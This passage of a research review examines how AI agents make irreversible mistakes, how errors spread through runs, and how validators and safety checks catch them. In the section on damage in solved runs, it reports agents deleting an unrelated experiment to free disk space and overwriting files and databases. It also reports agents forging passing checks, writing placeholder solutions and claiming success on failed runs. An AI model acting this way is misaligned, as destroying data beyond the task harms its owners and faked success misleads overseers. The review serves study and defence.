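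At the other extreme, the Sokoban tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used have up to 78 boxes. A Sokoban success rate is therefore weak evidence about dead ends unless the test also records how failed runs ended.

### When looking is the mistake

In most tests of agents, reading information may waste a call but can't remove an option. But getting information can have side effects, such as when opening an email sends a read receipt or a laboratory test uses up the only sample.

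Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built a test around this possibility with an invented rule about time travel. The agent can read records of the past and then travel back once to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. For example, once the agent has seen a photo of an event, it can no longer prevent that event.

In one of the stories, a dance troupe needs its golden dragon head on the van and has to wait at the right gate. The head gets left behind seven times in ten, and the gate is equally likely to be east or west. The agent can go back and load the head, and it can tell the troupe which gate to use. Two of the available records matter:

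- The parade notice names the gate. Without it, the agent has to guess and succeeds half the time at best.
- A photo of the hall, taken after the van left, shows whether the head is still there. The agent doesn't need this, because it can load the head in either case.

An agent that reads only the notice and then loads the head is certain to succeed. If it also looks at the photo, there is a 70% chance it sees the head still in the hall, in which case it can't load the head. Looking at the photo therefore cuts its chance of success from 100% to 30%.

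The test has 60 such stories, and an exact solver calculates the best action at every point. In 30 of them, one record is a trap like the photo. In 15, the agent must read a particular record to do well. In the last 15, reading a record fixes a fact, but the information is worth it. The last two groups help detect agents that avoid traps simply by reading less. Each model played every story 12 times under each version of the rule.

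The table shows the 30 stories with traps. In the harmless version, reading had no effect on what the agent could change.

| Model | Read the trap, harmless version | Read the trap, time-travel rule | Success, harmless version | Success, time-travel rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 94% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 94% | 76% |
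| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 73% | 45% |
| Best possible play | – | 0% | 94% | 91% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly in the harmless version, so the stories were not too hard for them. They also understood the time-travel rule. After they saw something in a trap that ruled out the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never tried to make it. Sonnet tried in about two fifths of such cases, but nearly always wrote that the attempt would fail and usually added that it had nothing to lose by trying. The models applied the rule after reading a record, but they often failed to apply it before reading one.

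In one example, Haiku's task was to get a grandfather's calligraphy scrolls framed and hung. Haiku correctly worked out that travelling back immediately would succeed with probability 0.6. It also wrote that if the framer's photo showed unframed scrolls, the task would fail whatever it did. Haiku still looked at the photo first, which lowered the chance of success to 0.3, and never compared the two probabilities. Given the same task, DeepSeek Flash wrote that looking at the photo could only hurt, and travelled back at once.

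Surprisingly, Sonnet did worse than Haiku, a smaller model from the same family. Sonnet wrote less than half as much as Haiku before acting at each step, and each model's trap readings tended to follow shorter answers. Zhang did not control how long the models reasoned, so this is only a correlation.

#### One reminder or many

Zhang then added reminders in three ways. The first was a single sentence in the rule, just below the list of records, saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible. The second put the same reminder under every record, including those that were harmless to read. The third was a note under each record naming the fact, if any, that could no longer be changed once the record was read.

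| Model | No reminder | One reminder in the rule | Same reminder on every record | Note naming the fixed fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 27% | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 71% | 70% | 81% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the model read the trap. For Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, a single reminder prevented between a third and a half of these readings, while a reminder on every record prevented most of them. Reminders that named the fixed fact worked no better than generally worded ones. The models could evidently work out which records were dangerous, but needed a prompt to do so for each record they considered. All three still read the records they needed in at least 95% of runs, so the reminders didn't just discourage reading.

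The experiment doesn't show whether the position of the reminder or its repetition made the difference. Repeating one sentence several times in the rule might have worked just as well. In the stories where a record fixes a fact but is still worth reading, Zhang also didn't try putting the reminder on every record, and it could do harm there by discouraging the agent from reading them.

The exact percentages depend heavily on wording. Paraphrasing the rule without changing its meaning raised the share of runs in which Sonnet read the trap from 56% to 77%, but lowered Luna's from 39% to 25%. Also, no independent human readers have checked the stories yet. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted them under Zhang's direction, and other runs of the same model checked them and agreed with the solver on all 420 solutions.

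### Budgets that bind the whole plan

With a budget, the losing step can look harmless because nothing in the current state is missing. Suppose a traveller has $500 for a trip and still needs a hotel and a train, and the cheapest suitable train costs $200. A hotel for $350 is within the budget, but paying for it leaves only $150. In general, if an agent has spent c, the cheapest way to buy everything it still needs costs m and the budget is B, the goal is reachable only while

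c + m ≤ B.

The goal becomes unreachable at the first non-refundable payment that breaks this condition. The agent may not notice until a later payment fails, because it would have to know the prices of things it has not yet looked up to check the condition in time.

*DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with limits of this kind. In 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, the agent had to write a minute-by-minute itinerary with transport, hotels, meals, sights and a full list of costs. In 120 shopping tasks, it had to fill a cart that met the customer's requirements, often at the lowest total price. A program checked the results against fixed rules.

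Choosing the cheapest version of each item can make the whole cart more expensive. Suppose a customer needs shoes and a jacket and has a coupon for $50 off any order of at least $200. The cheapest shoes cost $90 and the jacket costs $95, for a total of $185, which is too low for the coupon. With $110 shoes, the total is $205, and the coupon reduces it to $155.

The best model in January 2026, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, produced fully correct results in 35.0% of travel tasks and 54.2% of shopping tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning scored 22.7% and 45.0%. Without reasoning, it got only 6.7% of travel tasks right but did just as well on shopping tasks (45.8%). Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date.

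The travel score covers eight aspects of a feasible plan, such as opening hours, travel times and correct costs. GPT-5.2's plans failed fewer than one of the eight on average, but one failure is enough to spoil a trip. An agent that gets each of eight independent aspects right 95% of the time gets all eight right only 66% of the time. Scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven.

The team examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning. The largest group of errors concerned the plan as a whole, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping (some runs contained several). But this group includes overlapping activities and repetitive restaurants as well as bad combinations of items and coupons, and the paper doesn't count overspending separately. Agents also missed limits that the user had not mentioned, such as a flight with only two seats left for a party of four.

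None of the travel errors was strictly a dead end, because the agents only looked up information and wrote an itinerary, which they could have revised at any time before handing it in. The results show how often agents break limits on a whole plan, but not how they would behave if each booking were final.

An agent can also make a solvable task unreachable by using up its budget of calls or time, even if it never changes anything in the world. Some agents with a critic ran out of their budget in the planning tests.

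### From artificial rules to real systems

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave up some realism to get explicit rules that let a program check every action. GridProbe and the time-travel stories are also less realistic for this reason. Without such rules, nobody could be certain which push or record made the goal unreachable. On a real server, investigators usually have to work out afterwards which step did so, and they may disagree about whether recovery was still possible.

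Failure rates in Sokoban don't carry over to ordinary software. Sokoban is hard because so many pushes make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas ordinary software often has an undo button, a recycle bin or a backup, so the puzzles probably overstate the danger in this respect. But a Sokoban player knows that boxes can't be pulled, while an agent on a server has to find out whether a deletion is final, which may depend on settings it hasn't looked at.

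The time-travel rule is even further from ordinary work, and Zhang notes that agents in real situations are rarely told so openly about the consequences of looking. Real cases could be harder because the agent gets no warning. Some could also be easier, because models have probably read a lot about read receipts and single-use samples but nothing about this rule.

Zhang's findings suggest putting a warning in each tool's description instead of once in the agent's general instructions. Zhang did not test this with real tools. In the closest evidence Zhang cites, a test of function calls by Kovalenko and Redchych, hints in the documentation about the functions' effects made no measurable difference.

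## How an early mistake spreads through a run

A mistake spoils only the step where it occurs if no other step depends on it. An agent that fills in 30 unrelated forms and gets one wrong has still done 29 correctly. But when later steps rely on earlier ones, a single mistake can ruin everything that follows. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a simulated robot handling several cubes, whose plan has the right arm grasp one cube and then reach for another without putting the first down. Every later grasp with that arm needs an empty gripper, so the one missing step makes them all impossible.

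HORIZON is a benchmark that lengthens short tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92.6% of the shortest robot tasks, then in 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. If each part of a task succeeded 92.6% of the time regardless of the others, it would take about 34 parts for success to fall to 7.4%, but the robot had only three cubes. Joining the parts therefore made them much harder than they were alone. The model also wrote the robot's whole plan in advance, so it couldn't correct a mistake along the way.

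Planning errors, which include missing steps and wrong order, were the most common kind of failure in every domain Wang, Bai and colleagues studied. They made up 94.9% of failures on robot tasks, 79.3% on database tasks, 74.9% on website tasks and 36.7% on command-line tasks. The team also concludes that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but the published figures don't show this change because they break failures down by domain and model, not by length.

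The benchmark also has a category for small mistakes that build up over a run, but it accounts for only 0.1% of command-line failures and none elsewhere. This is probably due more to the labeling than to the agents' behavior, because a label that names the original cause of a failure does not record how far the failure spread. Measuring the spread requires judging every step.

### The first mistake in 2,518 runs

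*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 recorded agent runs: 1,851 in a Linux terminal, 565 repairing real software, and 102 analysing biological data. Terminal and coding runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. The terminal and coding agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may make fewer mistakes.

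A step counted as wrong if it met three conditions:

- It was a decision that changed something, not just a reading of information.
- It was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.
- It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

The first mistake is the earliest such step. Two people looked for it independently in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. (Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree.)

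A first mistake differs from a point of no return. On the server with one free slot, running Copy first makes the goal unreachable. That step would count as a mistake if the agent knew there was only one slot, but as correct if it had no way of knowing. Looking at the photo in Zhang's time-travel stories would never count as a mistake, because it only reads information. Agents also solved many tasks after a first mistake, so the third condition can't have meant a dead end in practice.

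| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong step | 343 | 779 |
| No wrong step | 808 | 588 |

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The 588 failures without a wrong step make up 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe them as building up gradually, with no single turning point. Some could also be runs in which the agent left something out and never tried a step that relied on it, which would leave no wrong action to mark.

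### Causes and consequences

Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the 6,967 wrong steps from coding and terminal runs into ten families and labeled each step as either a new error (a *root* fault) or a consequence of an earlier one.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid command | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning, such as a strategy that cannot work | 24.0% | 46% |
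| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment, such as a missing package | 6.9% | 75% |
| Six smaller families | 13.2% | 19% to 74% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures start with reasoning and planning, while faulty actions are mostly symptoms. The data on first mistakes partly support this, since 46% were reasoning or planning errors and 24% were action errors. But action errors are so common that they still account for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,150 root faults, more than any other family. More than half of the planning errors were consequences of earlier errors, so the conclusion fits reasoning errors better than planning errors.

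Mistakes involving missing prerequisites or wrong order fall into four families. "Skipped a step" is listed under planning, "missing setup" under tools and environment, "impossible action" (a step whose prerequisites don't hold) under reasoning, and "actions out of order" under action. When a second model sorted the same mistakes, it agreed with the first fairly well on the family (a kappa of 0.66) but poorly on the exact category (0.30). Rahman and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from single categories, and any share for ordering errors would depend heavily on which model did the sorting. The whole tools and environment family makes up 6.9% of mistakes, so missing setup can account for at most that much.

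Tool and environment faults made up 14% of mistakes in the first third of a run and about 3% in the last third. Rahman and colleagues attribute this drop to broken setups and missing dependencies, which cause trouble early. The share of root faults among all mistakes also fell, from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last, so most mistakes late in a run were consequences of earlier ones.

### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

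In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. In 72.6%, it continued without correcting it. Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so because of an error message. When there was no visible failure, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Coding agents failed to acknowledge 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of those runs. Terminal agents usually noticed, but they solved the task in only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In coding, a failing test exposes the error and a passing test confirms the repair, while terminal tasks offer less guidance. This is plausible, but the terminal tasks may also have been harder. The 76% figure could also be inflated, because an agent that repairs its code without writing that it had been wrong counts as not noticing.

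Within each of the two domains, recovery rates for agents that noticed their mistake and agents that didn't differed by at most two percentage points. Asking an agent to reflect on its errors may therefore do little unless the agent can also test a repair. This is only a correlation, though, and the mistakes that agents notice may be more serious than the ones they miss.

In 84.1% of failed coding and terminal runs, the last step was labelled correct. This figure includes failed runs with no wrong step, so it overstates how often agents end on a correct step after making a mistake.

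Newer models can also fail without any visible sign. The company Turing tested agents on 45 difficult tasks from its own set of terminal tasks, with 3,600 runs across ten configurations. Agents in failing runs checked their work and claimed success about as often as agents in passing runs. Often the agent had misread the task at the start and its check relied on the same misreading, so an agent's own check is poor evidence of success when the mistake came before the check was written.

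### A calculation from the error rates

The step labels make it possible to estimate how errors cluster. Let a be the chance that a step is wrong after a correct step, and b the chance that it is wrong after a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues report both rates. Suppose, for simplicity, that each step depends only on whether the previous one was correct. Then, starting from a correct step:

- the chance that the next 30 steps are all correct is (1 − a)³⁰;
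- a streak of wrong steps lasts 1 / (1 − b) steps on average;
- over a long run, the share of wrong steps approaches a / (a + 1 − b).

| | Coding | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Chance of 30 correct steps | 40% | 20% |
| Average streak of wrong steps | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of wrong steps, calculated | 4.8% | 11.2% |
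| Share of wrong steps, observed | 4.3% | 10.9% |

In coding, a step is about 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step, and in terminal work about 11 times. Because wrong steps cluster, more runs are free of mistakes than if the same wrong steps were scattered at random. Random scattering would leave only 27% of 30-step coding runs and 3% of 30-step terminal runs without a mistake.

The model's calculated shares of wrong steps are close to the observed ones, but it underestimates how many runs contain no wrong step. It predicts 40% of coding runs and 20% of terminal runs, while the observed figures were 54% and 55%. Differences in length explain some of this gap, since many runs had fewer than 30 steps. But terminal runs with any mistake had 7.5 wrong steps on average, so the mistakes were probably concentrated in certain runs, such as those with tasks too hard for the agent.

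This also means the 14-fold and 11-fold increases do not measure how much one mistake causes the next. Suppose half of all runs are easy and contain no mistakes, while in the other half, which are difficult, each step has a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever came before. A wrong step can only come from a difficult run, so the chance that the next step is also wrong is 20%. A correct step could come from either kind of run, so the chance that the next step is wrong is 8.9%. A mistake is therefore more than twice as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, although no mistake causes another.

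The model also doesn't account for the lasting effects of a mistake. It counts a run as recovered once the agent takes a correct step, even if that step leaves an earlier bad edit in place. Terminal agents returned to correct steps after an average of 2.4 wrong ones, yet 81% of terminal runs with a mistake failed. The model also counts all wrong steps equally, whether the agent mistyped a command or deleted a database. It is therefore useful for estimating how often mistakes start and cluster, but not for predicting whether a run will succeed.

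### Damage in runs scored as solved

A run can reach its goal and still do harm. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, an agent building a project ran out of disk space. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and destroyed weeks of computation. The run was scored as solved because the project was built.

As on the server with one free slot, a later step needed a resource, in this case storage. Deleting the directory freed that storage, and nothing else in the task relied on the deleted files. But the deletion harmed something the owner cared about that was not part of the stated goal, so checking the plan's prerequisites and goal would have revealed no error.

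A language model audited all the runs and identified 65 unsafe actions, including 19 file overwrites, 17 data deletions and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Of the 65 actions, 54% were in steps labelled correct, because the labels only concern progress on the task.

Irreversible destructive actions were rare in solved runs, occurring in 3 to 14 of 1,151 (0.3% to 1.2%), depending on which of two models judged them. But an agent that does thousands of jobs would do such damage regularly, and its success rate would not show it. Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check.

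### Finding the first mistake

If a program could reliably find the first mistake, developers could fix the cause instead of its consequences. Models have struggled with this. In *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent runs with labelled errors, the best model scored 11% at finding the errors.

Rahman and colleagues built a larger test, TRAVERSE, from 1,423 of their runs. Six models each read whole runs and had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. The table shows how often the models identified the exact step in runs that contained a mistake.

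| Judge | Coding | Terminal | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The science runs were much shorter, which probably explains the higher scores, but only 38 of them contained a mistake. In coding, GPT-5.5's answer was within three steps of the mistake 48.7% of the time. That may be enough for a developer who reads the surrounding steps, but not for a program that has to undo the exact step. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026.

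When Rahman and colleagues tested how well judges recognise that a run contains a mistake, the best F1 scores were 69.9% in coding and 88.2% in terminal work. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake with the share of runs containing mistakes that the judge flags. Mistakes were so common that a judge that flagged every run would score about 68% and 86%. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the team's view that recognising that a run contains a mistake is much easier than locating it. The judges also erred in different directions. In coding, about two in five of the runs that GPT-5.5 flagged contained no mistake, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the runs with mistakes.

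#### A small model trained for the job

The team then trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step as correct or wrong. Most steps are correct, so a model could do well on average by approving everything. To prevent this, the training reward multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout approved by the share of wrong steps that it caught. If Scout approves every step, the second share is zero, so the reward for those steps is also zero.

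Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, including in science, which was not part of its training. It also helped select the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, selecting with Scout gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% for selecting with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for single attempts by the best agents. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, selecting with Scout gave 78.0%, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent.

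Choosing between finished attempts works when each one runs in its own copy of the environment. It would not have saved the deleted experiment, because Scout evaluates a run only after the damage is done. Rahman and colleagues suggest using a model like Scout to stop an agent at its first mistake, but they did not test this. Doing so would be harder, because Scout would not have the later steps as evidence. Reviewers that check a plan before it runs have the same limitation.

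### Short-sighted first choices

Some first mistakes come from choosing whatever looks best at the moment, as when a household robot puts down a mug that it still has to heat. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a supplied network of facts. Each network contained a path to the answer, and the study compared four ways of choosing the next link.

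With *single step*, the agent takes the link with the best immediate score. *Beam search* keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by immediate scores. *Lookahead* simulates a few more steps before choosing. FLARE, the team's method, simulates many continuations and uses their outcomes to revise its rating of the first step. It then takes one step and plans again.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
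|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average position of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

A trap here is a link that scores well immediately but leads to a poor result. To test whether the first choice mattered, the team forced every method to start with the same kind of link. The methods all performed about equally well when they started with the correct link, and all failed when they started with a trap. This is stronger evidence than the averages that the first choice matters, because the team changed only the first step.

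The paper also proves that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose option A scores higher than option B, but A leads nowhere and B leads to a reward of M. An agent that looks only at the scores takes A and gets nothing, however large M is. Keeping several paths can also fail, because enough wrong options that score higher than B could crowd it out, but looking one step further reveals the reward.

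But the reward for a step may come later than the last step the agent considers. Suppose an agent working on the server with one free slot rates each possible first step by how many parts of the goal it can then achieve within a certain number of steps.

| Steps considered, including the first | Starting with Copy | Starting with Archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 (new database takes the traffic) | 1 (archive is off-site) |
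| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

The two starts look equally good until the agent considers all four steps, and FLARE simulates only three by default. After three steps, both starts would have achieved the same number of goals. FLARE might still choose correctly, because a language model rates the simulated paths and could give a lower rating to the one where the slot is full.

On household tasks in ALFWorld, FLARE raised a ReAct agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. A model that reasoned before acting and was trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4%, so training can achieve about as much as explicit simulation. Wang, Wu and colleagues treat step-by-step reasoning as choosing by immediate scores. This description fits the models they mainly tested, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, but it fits newer reasoning models less well because they can work through later steps before choosing. In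 tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which would be very hard to do by judging each step only on its immediate appeal.

Simulation also requires knowing what each step would do. In the question-answering tests, the agent could follow a link in simulation and see exactly where it led. An agent on a live server can't try Copy and then undo it, so it needs an accurate description of what Copy requires and what it changes.

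## Checking a plan against explicit rules

With an accurate description of every step, a program can test a whole plan before the agent touches the server. Such a validator keeps its own copy of the state and works through the plan in order:

1. It begins with the facts in the starting state.
2. It looks up the next step's prerequisites. If one is not in the current state, it stops and reports the step and the missing fact.
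3. Otherwise, it removes the facts that the step makes false, adds those it makes true and moves on to the next step.
4. After the last step, it checks that the state contains the whole goal and reports anything missing.

Suppose an agent plans Copy, Switch, Delete old, Archive, Upload for the server with one free slot.

| Step | Prerequisites | Result | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy | old database, slot free | Passes | old database, new database, traffic on old |
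| 2. Switch | new database | Passes | old database, new database, traffic on new |
| 3. Delete old | old database, traffic on new | Passes | new database, traffic on new, slot free |
| 4. Archive | old database, slot free | Fails: no old database | – |
| 5. Upload | archive on server | Not checked | – |

The validator's report is correct but directs the agent to the wrong step. If the agent moved Archive ahead of Delete old, the validator would just report the full slot instead. Neither message mentions Copy, the first step, which made the goal unreachable.

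The best-known validator is *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which checked several thousand plans for an international planning competition. When a step fails, VAL can also list the facts that would have to change for it to work. It doesn't list the steps that would change those facts, because in the worst case finding them is as hard as planning.

VAL also checks steps that take time, where a condition may have to hold throughout. Howey and colleagues worked on plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while some activities drained it and sunlight recharged it. Such a condition can hold at the start and end of a period but fail in between. One of their example conditions is t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but about −0.44 at t = 0.5, so VAL has to find where the curve crosses zero.

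### Errors in the validator

Validators can have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the validator VAL could treat two different facts as the same. With objects named OA, OB, O and AOB, it did not distinguish P(O, AOB) from P(OA, OB), apparently because each pair of names runs together into the same string. They used this bug to construct wrong plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that contained a step with no prerequisites.

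Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore wrote their own validator and used a theorem prover to prove that it accepts a plan if and only if the task description is well formed and the plan is valid. The proof does not cover the code that reads the input files, and it cannot show that the description matches the real server.

### Checking a plan and searching for one

A validator checks only a few facts per step, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. On plans from 27 competition domains, VAL took at most 0.63 seconds per plan, and the validator proven correct took at most 5 seconds.

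Checking whether the goal is still reachable is much harder, because there is no plan to follow. In the worst case, a search has to examine every state the available steps can lead to, and n facts allow up to 2ⁿ states. The server has seven facts, which allow 128 states, but only ten can occur. A task with 100 facts allows more than 10³⁰ states.

Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a task has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and no known method solves all its cases quickly.

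Simpler steps don't necessarily help. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bylander's result still holds when every step has at most two prerequisites and two effects. Four of the server's five steps stay within those limits, and the fifth, Upload, exceeds them by one effect.

These are worst-case results, and many real tasks are far easier. For example, the solver in GridProbe checked after every push whether a Sokoban level with up to three boxes was still solvable.

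### Finding the point of no return

A validator and a search can together find the step that made the goal unreachable. The validator lists the states the plan passes through before its first failure, and the search tests whether the goal is reachable from each of them. For the database plan, the goal is reachable from the starting state but not from the state after Copy, so Copy is the step that made it unreachable.

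A program can find the step that made the goal unreachable without testing every state. Once the goal is unreachable, it stays unreachable, because a route from any later state would also give the earlier state a route through it. The program can therefore test the state in the middle of the plan, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. A plan of 1,000 steps needs about ten tests.

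The combination also shows which failures an agent can still repair. The plan Archive, Copy, Switch fails at Copy, but the goal is still reachable from the state before that step, and the agent only has to insert Upload. No change to the later steps can repair the plan that starts with Copy.

When a full search takes too long, planners use faster tests. One assumes that steps never make a fact false. If the goal is unreachable even under this assumption, it is unreachable in reality. But the test can miss dead ends, as in the server example. After Copy, it assumes that Delete old would free the slot while leaving the old database in place, so Archive still looks possible. The test detects the problem only after Delete old has run, two steps too late. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) shows that in some standard planning domains, such undetected dead ends can be arbitrarily deep.

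Other quick tests make the opposite mistake and rate a state as hopeless when the goal is still reachable. The main estimate in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) occasionally does this, so if every state left to explore looks hopeless, the planner runs a second, reliable test before it reports that the task has no solution. An agent's checker would need a similar safeguard before it told a user that a job was impossible.

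There is also no general shortcut for ruling out dead ends in advance. According to *The FF Planning System* (2011), deciding whether a task is free of them is itself PSPACE-complete.

### Pairing a model with a checker

A validator can reject a plan but can't write a better one. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model write the plan and external checkers test it. The problems they find go back to the model, which tries again until the plan passes every check of the hard rules or the system runs out of attempts. The paper named this arrangement LLM-Modulo and described its general form, although it cites earlier systems that worked in a similar way.

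The checkers have to be *sound*, meaning that they never accept a plan that breaks their rules. This guarantee holds for any model, though the loop fails more often with a weak one.

With feedback from VAL, the share of solved tasks rose to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% in Logistics. It reached only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. If each round had an independent one-in-three chance of success, 99.8% of tasks would be solved after 15 rounds. So some tasks must have been much harder for the model than others, or it must have kept making the same mistakes.

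Samani and Atkeson (2026) review a similar experiment in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 Blocksworld problems, and feedback from a validator raised this to 88. When GPT-4 judged the plans instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

The claim in the LLM-Modulo paper's title that LLMs can't plan is out of date, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues without a checker. But a validator would still have stopped any invalid plans among the model's failures from running.

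### SAGE: typed errors for household plans

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to household robots in the AI2-THOR simulator. It uses about 250 lines of Python instead of a full PDDL description. The program tracks where the robot has arrived, which object it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. For example, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand before it can pick something up, and it must have opened a container before it can put something inside.

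A language model first splits the task into two to five subgoals and writes steps for each. A program then checks the steps as a validator does, stopping at the first violation. It returns a fixed label for the type of error, such as "no find before pick" or "place in wrong location", and the model rewrites that part of the plan. If a step fails during execution, the model rewrites only the remaining steps of the current subgoal. In tests with one deliberately caused failure per task, replanning this way took 1.18 model calls on average, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replan the whole task.

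Bui and colleagues also added the checker to planners that had no checks of their own. Across four models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 actions with unmet prerequisites. The table shows how much adding the checker increased the share of steps that the simulator accepted.

| Planner | Increase in accepted steps | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a plan | 10.7 points | Yes |
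| Chain-of-thought | 8.1 points | No |
| Plan divided into subgoals | 4.1 points | No |
| SAGE, which already checks its plans | 1.6 points | No |

The simulator doesn't use SAGE's rules to decide which steps to accept, so its decisions are better evidence than the checker's own score. But more accepted steps don't necessarily mean more finished tasks. On household tasks from *Embodied Agent Interface*, the checker raised the share of executable plans by 3.6 to 3.7 percentage points for two small models and lowered it by 1.5 points for a larger one. The share of plans that finished the task didn't change.

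SAGE counts a plan as valid if every step is applicable, and its checker doesn't test whether the plan reaches the goal. A plan in which a robot puts down a mug before heating it would pass. The models tested were small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and stronger models probably make fewer of the errors that SAGE catches.

### Safety contracts for robots

A plan can satisfy every prerequisite and still be dangerous, as when a robot fills a kettle beside a live wire in the tests by Son and colleagues. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, address this with rules about the state itself. Their system, SafeGate, compiles a contract for each task with three kinds of condition:

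- An *invariant* must hold in every state.
- A *guard* must hold just before a particular kind of action.
- An *abort condition* describes a danger that must never arise.

To check a plan with actions a₁ to a_L, the system simulates the states s₀ to s_L that the plan would pass through. Every invariant must hold in every state, no abort condition may hold in any state, and a guard on action aᵢ must hold in sᵢ₋₁, the state just before the action. For the kettle, "no water next to a live wire" could be an invariant. The plan would then fail the check at the step that fills the kettle, even though the step itself would work.

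An abort condition is the negation of an invariant, so the two serve the same purpose in this check. A guard works like an extra prerequisite added for safety. If the plan fails the check, the planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair it before SafeGate rejects the task. Any violation during the run stops the robot.

SafeGate also screens each command before planning starts, and most of the published evidence concerns this screening. On a benchmark of 230 commands, it authorised 77 of the 83 safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. It rejected two of the remaining six safe commands and asked for more information about the other four. GPT-4o with a custom prompt also authorised no unsafe commands, but it authorised only 43 of the safe ones.

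These results don't cover the contracts, because the benchmark stopped before SafeGate compiled any. In the 30 simulated scenarios, SafeGate blocked every task at the command stage, so no contract had to stop a plan there either. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts on a real robot and describe them as useful, but give no error rates. The contracts state safety rules clearly, but there is little evidence so far on how well they work.

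### Soteria: proofs for plans with branches

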